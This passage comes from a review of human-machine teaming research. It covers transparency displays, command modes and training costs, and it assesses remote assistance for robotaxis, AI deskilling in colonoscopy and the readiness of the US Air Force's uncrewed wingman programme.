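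In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, so they could compare them without the program's help. Showing the program's reasons then helped little, and it worsened the performance of people who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency. Bhaskara also describes a 2015 route-planning experiment in which people spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasons. They used more fuel when it showed both reasons and predictions than when it showed reasons alone.

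Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments in which a program recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the program was right 80% of the time. The fuller display showed how it had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful participant could find the mistake.

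The fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. The researchers then let participants choose the display for each mission, reasoning that people read information more carefully when they have asked for it, but accuracy did not improve. Participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a wrong choice would cost them more money.

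Other experiments by the same group had more favourable results. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* found that fuller displays made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload, but telling people to slow down and check when their trust was misplaced brought no further benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments with this task and found gains in accuracy and speed and lower reported workload.

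When an interface improves accuracy, some of the gain can come from people agreeing with the program more often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some experiments found no benefit from transparency, and that some found less accurate use because people became biased towards agreeing. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time, and a new display makes people five points more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. They gain four points of accuracy from accepting more good advice and lose one from accepting more bad advice, so average accuracy rises by three points even though they catch fewer of the program's errors. Evaluations of an interface therefore have to report separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

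In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether the recommendation itself discourages people from checking. They gave 142 students no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Students who saw extra information also judged whether it had been accurate.

Students given recommendations chose faster and more accurately, but they were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. A designer who removes the recommendation makes people more careful but also lowers their scores, at least when the program is usually right.

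The evidence on confidence displays is also mixed. Listing uncertainties helped Mercado's participants reject bad plans, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found, in another vehicle task, that showing the program's confidence did not make people use its advice more accurately. This may be because a statement about fog and speed gives a person something specific to check, while a confidence rating shows only the amount of doubt.

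Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. This is consistent with the earlier meta-analysis of human-AI pairs, in which explanations made no significant difference. Neither result proves that the average effect is zero, and an average over such different displays would be of little use to a designer. In these experiments, the machine's reasons seem to help most when a person can quickly compare them with information the machine lacks, and less when they are ambiguous or the person could have decided without them.

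### Four ways of giving orders

Under *direct control*, the person steers the machine, which leaves little attention for others. With *approval*, the person is in the loop: the machine asks before acting and does nothing if it gets no answer. With a *veto*, the person is on the loop: the machine acts unless stopped, so its mistakes go through when the person is busy or distracted. An operator can also call a *play*, a named template that directs several vehicles at once.

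*Teammates Instead of Tools*, the experiment with simulated drones by Rebensky and colleagues (2022), compared versions of approval and veto with two lower levels of autonomy. Participants worked with four drones that flew themselves and photographed soldiers. The task was to mark each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a road without enemies for a convoy. Every participant flew a five-minute mission in each condition, and the researchers varied the order:

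- *manual*, in which the drones found targets and the person labelled them;
- *advice*, in which the drones also suggested a label;
- *consent*, in which the drones filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it;
- *veto*, in which the drones labelled and confirmed the target, and the person could correct it afterwards.

In each mission the drones missed two targets, and in every condition except manual they also mislabelled two. The results below are for 41 people.

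| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice on the first three measures, and did not differ significantly from each other. Advice saved people almost no work, because they still had to examine each picture and enter the label. Several complained about this, which may be why they rated advice the least effective.

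The paper's discussion section ranks consent best overall, including on the choice of road, but one person chose a wrong road with consent and nobody did with advice. All these counts are too small to rank the conditions. The better argument for consent is that participants corrected more of the drones' wrong labels and found more of the missed targets with consent than with veto. The screen layout may have contributed to that difference. With consent, each new target appeared on a tab marked "urgent" until the person dealt with it, whereas with veto it went straight to a tab marked "solved", so nothing prompted the person to look.

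Judging by the scores, people with a veto corrected on average only about one of the drones' four errors per mission, and people in the consent condition did hardly better. This rough estimate assumes 26 targets per mission, though the paper gives the number as 24 in one place and 26 in another. With 26 targets, drones left entirely alone would have handled 22 correctly, or 85%, while people with a veto reached 88.5%, or about 23.

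Rebensky and colleagues excluded six people whose trust or distrust was unusually high or low, who may be the most likely to misuse such a system. Their veto condition was also lenient, because participants could correct a label at any time during the mission. A veto over a weapon works only until the weapon fires, as with the 30-second limit in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that the best form of command may depend on the risk, with consent for reconnaissance and advice for missile strikes.

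Approvals also take more time as the fleet grows. With four drones and 24 targets in five minutes, a participant had to confirm a target every 12 or 13 seconds. If each confirmation took five seconds, confirmations would take up 40% of the participant's time. With eight drones, they would take up 80%, which is above the 70% at which performance tends to fall.

Plays avoid this growth. In the US military's IMPACT project, described in the 2018 article, an operator can call a play, such as reconnaissance of a route by a given number of aircraft and ground vehicles, and software plans the details. The operator can revise the constraints behind a plan and ask for the reasons, so the design includes some directability as well as observability. But someone has to write each play in advance, and when no play fits the situation, the operator has to return to slower forms of command. Mercado and Stowers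 tested displays for a simulated planner of this kind. They varied what the display showed, not how people gave orders, so we can't tell from their results whether plays work better than approvals or vetoes.

### Operator time and attention

Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase workload, but the three experiments in Bhaskara's review that measured workload found no increase. Response times did not change in Mercado's experiment, rose in the replication by Stowers and colleagues, and fell in the Australian experiments. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, cited in the 2018 article, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

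A few extra seconds spent on one request matter more when other requests are waiting. In the earlier example of one person with 14 aircraft, five more seconds of reading per request would raise the average time to an answer from 1.7 minutes to 3.2. An explanation that saved five seconds per request would cut it to one minute. Laboratory tasks that present one decision at a time do not capture this effect.

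Experiments can understate other costs. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that detailed displays may be cluttered or slow to load in real operations. They left both problems out of their experiment to avoid discouraging participants from choosing the more detailed display.

### Design and user testing

To know what to show, designers have to study the people, the work and the place before they build the interface. The National Academies' committee recommends field observation and interviews. As an example of what happens without them, it cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but unusable in clinics in Thailand. The researchers discovered only in the field that the clinics' surroundings and working practices were the reasons. The committee contrasts this with clinical programs that succeeded after developers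 and users repeatedly exchanged ideas during design.

The committee says this work needs people from computer science, human factors, systems engineering and the study of organisations. It also wants tests at and beyond the limits of the machine's competence, where people most need a good interface, but finds little guidance on how to run them. It does not estimate the budget, staff or hours this work would require.

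### Fitting the interface to existing equipment

Participants in the Rebensky experiment had two monitors side by side, one with a map and the list of targets and the other with live video from four drones. A fighter pilot has less space for screens and is also flying the aircraft. An air force can give the pilot a separate tablet instead of altering the aircraft's built-in displays, but then the pilot has one more screen to check.

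The committee recommends mapping in advance what else depends on the new system, so that an organisation knows which later steps will suffer if the AI degrades or fails. Waymo's hotline for emergency services had such a dependency during the San Francisco power cut. The committee does not estimate the cost of this mapping either.

### Retesting after the machine changes

An interface that works well now may not suit a later version of the machine or a larger fleet. The break-even figures from Mercado's experiment show that a person's corrections can go from helpful to harmful as the machine improves. Waymo's confirmation requests suited a small fleet but not a large one.

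The machine can also get worse without any change to its software. The committee warns of *concept drift*, in which the relationship between a program's inputs and the right answers changes over time. A program that learned to find targets in one region may fail in another, even though its display looks the same. In 2022 the committee found that the US Department of Defense had no system for periodically checking for drift or for telling operators how well a program suited their current problem.

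It recommends that organisations track software changes for unintended effects on people's work, ask users for feedback after every update, and record unexpected behaviour. For the US Air Force, it proposes a permanent AI maintenance workforce, comparable to the one for aircraft, to look after the data, check accuracy and decide when a model needs retraining. It gives no staffing numbers or budget, but treats this work as a recurring cost for as long as the system is in use.

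## What it costs to train people for the team

Besides staff to maintain the machine, a human-machine team needs training for the people who work with it. They may have to learn four things, and they may need retraining in each for a different reason.

| What the person learns | Example | Why they may have to learn it again |
|---|---|---|
| To do the task unaided | Flying the aircraft by hand | Skill fades without practice |
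| To operate the machine | Sending it orders from a tablet | The controls change |
| To recognise when it is wrong | Knowing that fog misleads its cameras | Its errors change |
| To work with it as a team | Handing over a task in mid-mission | The members or the missions change |

### Why teaming can add to training

Johnson and Vera argue that machines usually become harder to use as they become more capable. They cite a 2011 account of an "autonomy paradox", in which the US Department of Defense invested in autonomy and its operating costs rose. Their explanation is that technology that works badly with people can make a job harder, so that it needs more people, training and expertise. They add that pilots typically need longer courses to qualify on advanced airliners than on earlier models.

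Johnson and Vera give no amounts for either example. Military operating costs could also have risen because forces flew more missions once they had the machines, which would not be a failure of teaming.

A simpler reason to expect more training is that people have more to learn when a machine joins the team, so the machine shortens training only if they can stop learning something else. The National Academies' committee writes that a person on a human-AI team has to understand their own role, the AI teammate, and how to interact with both the AI and the other people.

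How much training people need depends on what happens when the machine fails. An airline pilot who has to take over needs full flying skills and a good knowledge of the automation. Aurora's trucks, by contrast, pull off the road by themselves if nobody answers their request for help, so the company's remote assistants don't need to be trained as backup drivers. Interiano writes that they need only a basic driving licence, though some used to be commercially licensed drivers.

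### Learning when the machine is wrong

People can learn a machine's weak points from a warning, as in the bird experiment, or from experience, if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI pairs and found that participants received such feedback in only 98 of them, nearly always after every case.

They then estimated synergy with and without feedback. The figures are Hedges' *g* for the pair against its better member, with 95% ranges in brackets. The last column comes from the full statistical model, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the other two.

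| | No feedback | Feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback on outcomes, pairs did clearly worse than their better member. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is that pairs did better than their better member, but the range includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. For example, someone who sees that the AI relied on exclamation marks and then learns that it was wrong can be more careful the next time exclamation marks appear.

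The evidence for this is thin. None of the experiments varied whether participants got feedback, so those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers repeated the analysis with each of the other features the meta-analysis had considered, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But according to their list, the 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations come from only four papers, so one unusual paper could shift the result.

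Feedback may also teach people to follow the machine instead of correcting it. In the three experiments for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants came to agree more with the better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. More agreement brings the pair's score closer to the machine's, but agreement alone can't raise it above the machine's.

In all 370 comparisons, participants did laboratory or online tasks with no other work to attend to. Feedback is often slower and less complete outside the laboratory. For example, a convoy commander who rejects a route seldom finds out whether it would have been safe.

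A reliable machine is also hard to learn about because it makes few errors to learn from. The table assumes that errors occur at random.

| Machine's error rate | Errors expected in 30 cases | Chance of seeing none in 30 | Cases needed to see ten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 21% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 74% | 1,000 |

The National Academies' committee recommends that teams train with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that they can cope when the system fails. At two minutes a case, 1,000 cases with ten errors among them would take 33 hours. A trainer who picked 50 cases could show ten errors in an hour and 40 minutes. But trainees would then see errors at 20 times the real rate and might come to distrust a good machine, so the trainer would have to teach the real rate separately.

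### Skills for working with agents

*There's no “I” in HAT* (human-agent teaming), by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, lists what people need to work with software agents and robots. The list grows as the agent takes on more responsibility and as the team and its task become more complex.

| Situation | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Any team with an agent | Knowledge of teamwork and of each member's role, a liking for teamwork, an understanding of what the agent can do, and confidence in managing it |
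| The agent has more responsibility | Adaptability, an appropriate level of trust, team management skills, and the ability to consider a situation from the agent's position |
| The team or task is more complex | Skill in monitoring others' work, openness to new experiences, and resistance to the assumption that the agent will act like a person |

Monitoring takes judgement, because someone who checks too often neglects other work and someone who checks too rarely misses mistakes. The same balance determines how many robots a person can supervise.

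Much of the list comes from research on all-human teams. Rebensky and colleagues offer it as a starting point and did not test whether people with these skills do better with machines. One reason to doubt that they do is that openness to new experiences could lead to overreliance. The researchers expect open people to let an agent work without immediately overriding it, which helps only when the agent is right.

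Taking the agent's perspective raises a similar problem. Rebensky and colleagues borrow this skill from courses for people who work with colleagues from other cultures, where it reduces false assumptions. People can usually draw on a shared human psychology when they imagine how a colleague sees things. With a machine, the exercise could encourage the assumption that the researchers want people to resist, unless trainees also learn what the machine senses and how it reaches its decisions.

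Some of these qualities are personality traits that may not be trainable, so Rebensky and colleagues suggest selecting people who already have them. That would reduce the cost of courses but leave fewer candidates. They also suggest introducing agents in basic training, which would give people more time to learn what to expect from them.

### Practising together

The National Academies' committee describes three established ways of training all-human teams. In *procedural training*, members repeat a standard routine until they can follow it under stress. In *cross-training*, they learn one another's jobs. In *perturbation training*, trainers deliberately disrupt the task so that the team has to change how it communicates or divides the work. The committee reports that perturbation training has sometimes worked better than cross-training. Of the three, it also most closely resembles what a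 robust team has to do.

In 2022 the committee knew of no training materials made specifically for human-AI teams, and it asked researchers to test all three methods on such teams. It expected teamwork to be the hard part because the machines of the time did not understand basic ideas about it, so it advised trainers to concentrate on the task until machines improved. Agents built on newer language models may be easier to train with, but that needs testing too.

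The National Academies' committee recommends training the people and the AI as a unit, in simulations with unusual and unexpected events. It also suggests explaining the machine's behaviour during planning and debriefing, when people are less busy, which could spare operators from reading long explanations during a mission.

The US Navy has tried this kind of practice with fighter pilots. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes an exercise, reported in January 2026, in which pilots sat in cockpit simulators surrounded by domed screens and used touch-screen tablets to direct several uncrewed jets against simulated threats. According to FlightGlobal, the uncrewed jets were also simulated, and the pilots directed them while flying their own simulated F-35s.

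Fletcher reported in Military Times that the pilots had "successfully completed training" to control the drones. But NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, calls the event a demonstration and presents it as a way to develop tactics. The event therefore doesn't establish that any pilot is now qualified to direct uncrewed jets, or how long qualifying would take.

FlightGlobal also reports that the Navy issued its first round of contracts for early design work on an uncrewed fighter only in September 2025, so the pilots were presumably practising with a stand-in. Their practice at dividing attention between a tablet and a cockpit may carry over to the real aircraft, but what they learned about the machine's errors may not, because the finished software could fail in different situations.

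NAVAIR claims that pilots can fly more missions in a week in the simulator than in a year on outdoor ranges. If so, simulators are the practical way to give pilots enough experience of rare failures. But NAVAIR doesn't report how many hours the pilots spent on the exercise, what it cost or how well they did. It plans to add simulator sites at three air bases in Nevada and California.

### A manual for surprises

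Pilots also learn from manuals, which set out what the aircraft should do and how to respond when it doesn't. Search (2026) argues in the War on the Rocks article *A Rulebook for Surprises* that existing manuals prepare pilots badly for supervising software agents. Search is a test pilot who took part in flight tests of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, ready to take over from the software if necessary.

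Pilots of conventional aircraft learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an agent's unexpected behaviour can be correct. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A person would adjust the route, but an agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. The pilot has to judge whether this is a good idea or a fault, and Search raises the concern that pilots under stress will reject anything they don't understand.

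He proposes a single manual for supervising agents on any type of aircraft. It would:

- classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since an agent trained in a rectangular area might find a new kind of mission easier than an area of a different shape;
- express risks as probabilities instead of relying on a pilot's intuition;
- take account of how much attention the pilot has to spare;
- state who is responsible for the agent's behaviour as conditions change.

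The Air Force already has manuals for missions, such as medical evacuation, that apply to several types of aircraft. Search says he reviewed three volumes that an Air Force command has drafted on operating the uncrewed jets. But he says no guidance yet teaches people to judge whether an agent that does something surprising is "smart or broken".

A small calculation shows why probabilities would matter. Suppose that a good surprise brings a benefit *B*, a bad one does harm *C*, and overriding the agent brings neither. If *p* is the chance that the surprise is good, the pilot should let it continue only when

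*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the possible harm is 19 times the benefit, *p* has to be above 95%. A turn made on patrol far from other aircraft might meet that standard, but the same turn near another jet would not.

During Search's own test flight, the agent had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a marked area, and at one point it made an inappropriate turn. To reduce the risk of a collision, Search commanded a heading that the team had agreed beforehand. He had a prepared response and an expert on call, which a pilot in combat may lack. Someone also has to run enough tests to estimate the probabilities in the manual, and repeat them when the software changes. The manual would leave each pilot less to work out alone, but it would move some of that work to the test programme.

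### What robotaxi companies require

The companies that run driverless cars and trucks have published more about their training than the Navy did about its exercise. The table summarises what they told Senator Markey in the letters published with Interiano's. All seven also screen applicants' backgrounds or driving records.

| Company | Requirements for remote staff | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, at least five years' driving history | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice, skill tests |
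| May Mobility | US licence, experience of remote operations | Several days of basic instruction, simulations and certification, then supervised work with real vehicles |
| Motional | No licence requirement given | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work |
| Nuro | US licence, clean driving record | A qualification programme, without details |
| Tesla | US licence for at least three years | Classes, practice in a car, simulated cases, approval by a team leader |
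| Waymo | Licence from the US or the Philippines, five years' clean record, tests of colour vision and spatial recognition | A separate certificate for each type of request, renewed training every six months |
| Zoox | Valid licence, good computer and communication skills | Training to California's rules, with more when the tools or service area change |

These programmes mostly teach people to operate the company's tools and to interpret traffic scenes. They treat a driving licence as evidence that trainees can drive unaided. Waymo also gives lectures on what its driving system can do, and requires its staff in the Philippines to learn the road rules of the places where its cars drive.

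Several companies give staff the kind of feedback that most laboratory experiments lack. Waymo's trainees practise on recordings of real events, and team leaders review a sample of answers with staff every month. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. May Mobility turns badly handled cases into simulations. This feedback comes later than in the experiments and covers only selected cases, but it concerns the real machine.

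Waymo also reports that an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited its remote assistance programme, including the training, in 2025 and found that it followed an industry guideline. Such an audit doesn't show how often trained agents give correct answers, and none of the letters includes that figure.

None of them gives a cost in money either. The only total training length given is Motional's 60 days. That is roughly 340 hours per person if it means calendar days (about 43 working days), or about 480 hours if it means working days. These figures exclude trainers' time and the use of vehicles.

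As a rough example, keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock, as Waymo does, takes at least 294 people working 40 hours a week. If each renewal takes one day, two a year would use about 4,700 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. If a third of the staff left each year and each replacement needed 340 hours, initial training would use about 33,000 hours, or 18 full-time jobs. Under these assumptions, keeping experienced staff would save far more training time than shortening the renewals. Waymo does not publish its turnover or the length of its courses.

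### When an update changes the errors

After a software update, what people have learned about a machine may no longer be true. Suppose a machine handles 100 cases and fails only on the ten that are in fog. The person working with it has learned to do those ten by hand and gets nine right. An update fixes the fog problem, but the machine now fails on five cases at night. If nobody tells the person, they keep doing the fog cases by hand and accept the machine's five wrong answers at night.

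| | Before the update | After, with old habits | After, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Pair | 99% | 94% | 99.5% |

The machine's accuracy rises by five points and the pair's falls by five, so the pair is now less accurate than the machine alone. Retraining brings the pair to 99.5% if the person leaves the fog cases to the machine and does the night cases by hand, again getting nine in ten right. The example is invented, but the same thing could have happened in the bird experiment if an update had stopped the AI from confusing two woodpeckers while participants kept following the old warning.

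Rebensky and colleagues argue that agents can change quickly while people learn at a steadier pace, and that people may not know what changed or why. They expect adaptable, patient people to cope better with unannounced updates. A clear notice of what had changed would help everyone else too, though a developer can only announce new weaknesses it has found in testing.

The National Academies' committee expects that organisations will have to reassess their training constantly as machines gain new abilities. Zoox already adds training when it updates its tools or extends its service area, but its letter doesn't mention training for changes in the driving software's weak points. Search makes a related argument for his manual. He argues that with a common way of describing an agent's behaviour, one unit that understood a change could pass the guidance on to the whole fleet without amending each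 aircraft's manual.

Retraining may take only a modest number of hours. One hour for each monthly update would take a staff of 294 about 3,500 hours a year, or two full-time jobs. That assumes the developer can tell people which new errors to expect. If they have to discover the errors by experience, the earlier figures apply, and a machine that fails once in 100 cases could change again before anyone has seen ten failures.

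### When unaided skill fades

People who always work with a machine may become worse at working without it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues measured this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

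The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Examinations without AI | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations. If the estimate is right, doctors working without the AI would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand than before.

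The review points out that examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The patients may have differed, and detection may have changed over those months because of the season or for some other reason. A comparison with centres that did not introduce the AI could have helped rule this out. The review therefore treats the result as an early signal. It found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI, but it does not include a more recent prospective trial from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026).

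The AI could still be worth buying despite a loss of this size. Suppose the AI raises detection by 6 points when doctors use it, and unaided detection falls by 6 points. The hospital then finds more adenomas overall as long as doctors use the AI in more than half of examinations. If they use it in nine out of ten, average detection rises by 4.8 points. But when the system is down, every patient gets the weaker unaided examination, so the hospital is less robust even though its average has improved.

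Regular unaided work might preserve the skill, as periods of manual control may have done in earlier automation experiments. But if the AI adds 6 points to detection, doing one examination in ten without it lowers the average by 0.6 points, and the loss falls on the patients in those examinations. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this but take up doctors' time.

The remedy also depends on what the doctors lost. They may have become less able to recognise adenomas, or become used to the AI's markers and searched the screen less carefully. A hospital could find out by switching the AI off for a few weeks and tracking the detection rate. The rate should recover quickly if the doctors had only been searching less carefully, but they would probably need retraining if they had become less able to recognise adenomas.

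## How close teams are to routine use: the case of uncrewed wingmen

A human-machine team is mature when the machine works, trained people can operate it in real conditions, and someone has tested the team against its members working alone. Each condition needs separate evidence. The US Air Force, for example, has ordered uncrewed jets in quantity, but public reports on their flights mostly cover whether the jets work.

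### Readiness of the machine and of its users

Engineers often rate a machine's maturity by its *technology readiness level*, on a nine-point scale that NASA developed. A matching scale of *human readiness levels*, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published as a US standard in 2021, rates how well a design suits the people who will use it. The table paraphrases four of the nine levels.

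| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | Designers have tested parts of the user's job |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | The design has matured through detailed simulations |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | Typical users have tested the design there, with real hardware and software |
| 9 | The finished system has worked in real missions | People use it successfully, and someone keeps monitoring how they and the machine perform |

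A system can score high on technology readiness and low on human readiness because engineers can test a machine without its eventual users. The eye-disease program that failed in Thai clinics is an example. Human readiness can also be ahead at first, because designers can try out screens and procedures with a hidden person playing the machine, as Cooke's laboratory did. But the upper levels of human readiness require the real system.

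Neither scale requires comparing the team with its members working alone. A team could reach level 9 on both by doing its job well every day, even if the machine would do just as well without the person. Robotaxis are a much larger working deployment than the uncrewed jets, but the companies that run them won't disclose how often remote staff intervene.

### Who took part in the research, and where

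All 76 studies in the review by O'Neill and colleagues used simulations. The reviewers would have accepted field studies but found none that met their criteria. According to O'Neill, participants were typically students grouped into teams for the experiment, doing simulated tasks with limited consequences. The task was military or emergency work in 57 studies. Two simulators account for 33 of the 76 studies. One is Cooke's simulator of a drone crew, and the other is a program in which people direct uncrewed ground vehicles. The review's search ended in May 2020 and left out physical robots, so the review doesn't cover newer AI or people who work beside a robot.

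The choice of measurements also limits what these studies can show about robustness. Seventy studies measured performance, 39 workload and 24 trust, but only 15 measured coordination and six shared mental models. O'Neill adds that researchers almost never tracked changes in these measures over time, which they would have to do to see whether a team recovers from a failure.

The May 2026 review by Kargarnovin and colleagues covers 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025.

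| Subject | Share of the 104 studies |
|---|---|
| No specific industry | 22% |
| Gaming and entertainment | 19% |
| Aviation, military and defence | 12% |
| Emergency response and public safety | 11% |
| Healthcare | 9% |
| Transport and driving | 3% |
| All others | 26% |

These shares are based on each study's task or intended use, so a drone game played by students could count as military research. Kargarnovin and colleagues don't report how many studies took place in laboratories, who took part or how long the sessions lasted. They infer a shift since 2020 towards applied, higher-stakes settings from the keywords of newer papers, but a paper with "healthcare" among its keywords may still describe a simulation. They call for long-term field studies.

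Spenceley and Mehta's 2026 search-and-rescue experiment still resembles O'Neill's description. They recruited people with an average age of 24 and checked that they had never met. Teammates then got to know one another by planning a picnic for five to ten minutes.

One longer study, *Robots in the moral loop*, followed 62 military cadets for three months, long enough for habits to form, as they worked on command-and-control tasks. Of these, 41 had a robot assistant and 21 had a human assistant who gave the same support. Because every cadet had an assistant, the study can't show whether those with the robot did better than they would have done without one.

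Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues argue in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that research on human-machine teaming has no agreed requirements for good experiments, which often disconnects it from practical use. Researchers rely on simulations because real-world tests take a lot of time and money. Most of their test programs, known as testbeds, have been used in only one or two studies, and they range from flat grids to virtual reality. For example, of two experiments on how people's trust in a machine develops, one used a three-dimensional shooting game and the other a two-dimensional rescue task, which makes their results hard to compare.

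Verhagen and colleagues propose a shared library of team designs and modular testbeds in which researchers could swap the task, the machine or the team. Co-author Xi Jessie Yang, who also helped develop a classification of testbeds, says in the University of Michigan's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) that fragmented research has held the field back.

Shared testbeds would make results easier to compare, but not necessarily more realistic. Two simulators already dominated the studies that O'Neill reviewed, but using the same simulators didn't settle whether human-machine pairs outperform either member alone. Verhagen and colleagues therefore also want designers to base testbeds on real uses and involve the people who will work with the machines.

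### Ordering the aircraft before choosing the software

The Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen *collaborative combat aircraft*. In October 2022, the service had yet to settle how pilots would control them, according to *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022). It gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts for prototypes in April 2024, and the two designs first flew in August and October 2025, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. On 17 June 2026, the Air Force ordered both into production as the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A.

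The order covers three production lots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the price is classified, but an official put it at no more than a third of the price of an F-35, or less than about $30 million per aircraft. At the time, the stated goal was 150 aircraft by 2030, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Air Force Goes Split Buy*. The Air Force now wants at least 500 by 2032, and Stassis puts the whole planned fleet at 1,000.

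The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that both aircraft meet its mission requirements and that it awarded the contracts four months early. But it had not yet chosen the software that would fly them. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts* reports that the competition for this software was continuing, and Air Force Times counts six competitors.

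This order of events makes sense for an aircraft programme, since factories take years to set up and software is easier to replace. It suits teaming less well, because the software interprets the pilot's orders and decides how to carry them out. Pilots who train with one company's software may have to learn how different software behaves and where it fails if another company wins. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates that made an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, as in the earlier fog example. Progress on the airframe is therefore weak evidence of how ready the team is.

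### What the flight trials tested

In several publicly reported trials, a person directed one of the uncrewed jets or the MQ-20, an older jet used as a stand-in.

| Who gave the orders | Uncrewed jet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 pilot in the air (October 2026) | YFQ-44A | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |
| F-22 pilot (February 2026) | MQ-20 | Changed waypoints, flew a patrol, engaged an airborne threat |
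| F-35 pilot on the ground | MQ-20 | Changed waypoints, manoeuvred, sent tracking data to the F-35 |
| One operator on the ground (February 2026) | YFQ-42A | Flew a four-hour mission |

These trials show that an order can reach the jet and that its software can interpret it and carry it out. The F-35 trial also tested a satellite link, which lets the jet fly beyond direct radio range. Airforce Technology reports that the pilot used a tablet and that the flight lasted three and a half hours.

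None of the reports gives the pilot's workload, the number of mistakes or a result that can be compared with a flight by crewed aircraft alone. In the last two trials, the person giving orders wasn't flying. A pilot in a parked F-35 can look at a tablet for as long as needed, whereas a pilot in combat may have a second or two. In the Navy's simulator exercise, pilots flew and gave orders at the same time, but the Navy didn't publish how well they performed.

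The companies make stronger claims about the trials. In AviationPros' *GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration with MQ-20 Avenger*, an executive at the manufacturer calls the F-35 trial "the beginning of operational readiness". After that trial, the Air Force still planned to expand flight testing and develop tactics, according to Airforce Technology. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) lists higher mission success among the purposes of the four-hour flight but gives no success rate.

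Four flights are too few to measure even reliability well. If all four succeeded, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about one in two. Companies and air forces are also more likely to announce flights that went well.

A test of the team would have to compare it with other ways of doing the same mission. For example, an air force could compare a fighter directing two uncrewed jets with a group of crewed fighters, and with uncrewed jets following orders set before take-off. It could then repeat the missions with a broken data link or a surprise attack on the pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in mission success from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 missions for each arrangement. That is far too many to fly but possible in simulators, and fewer real flights could check whether the simulators are realistic.

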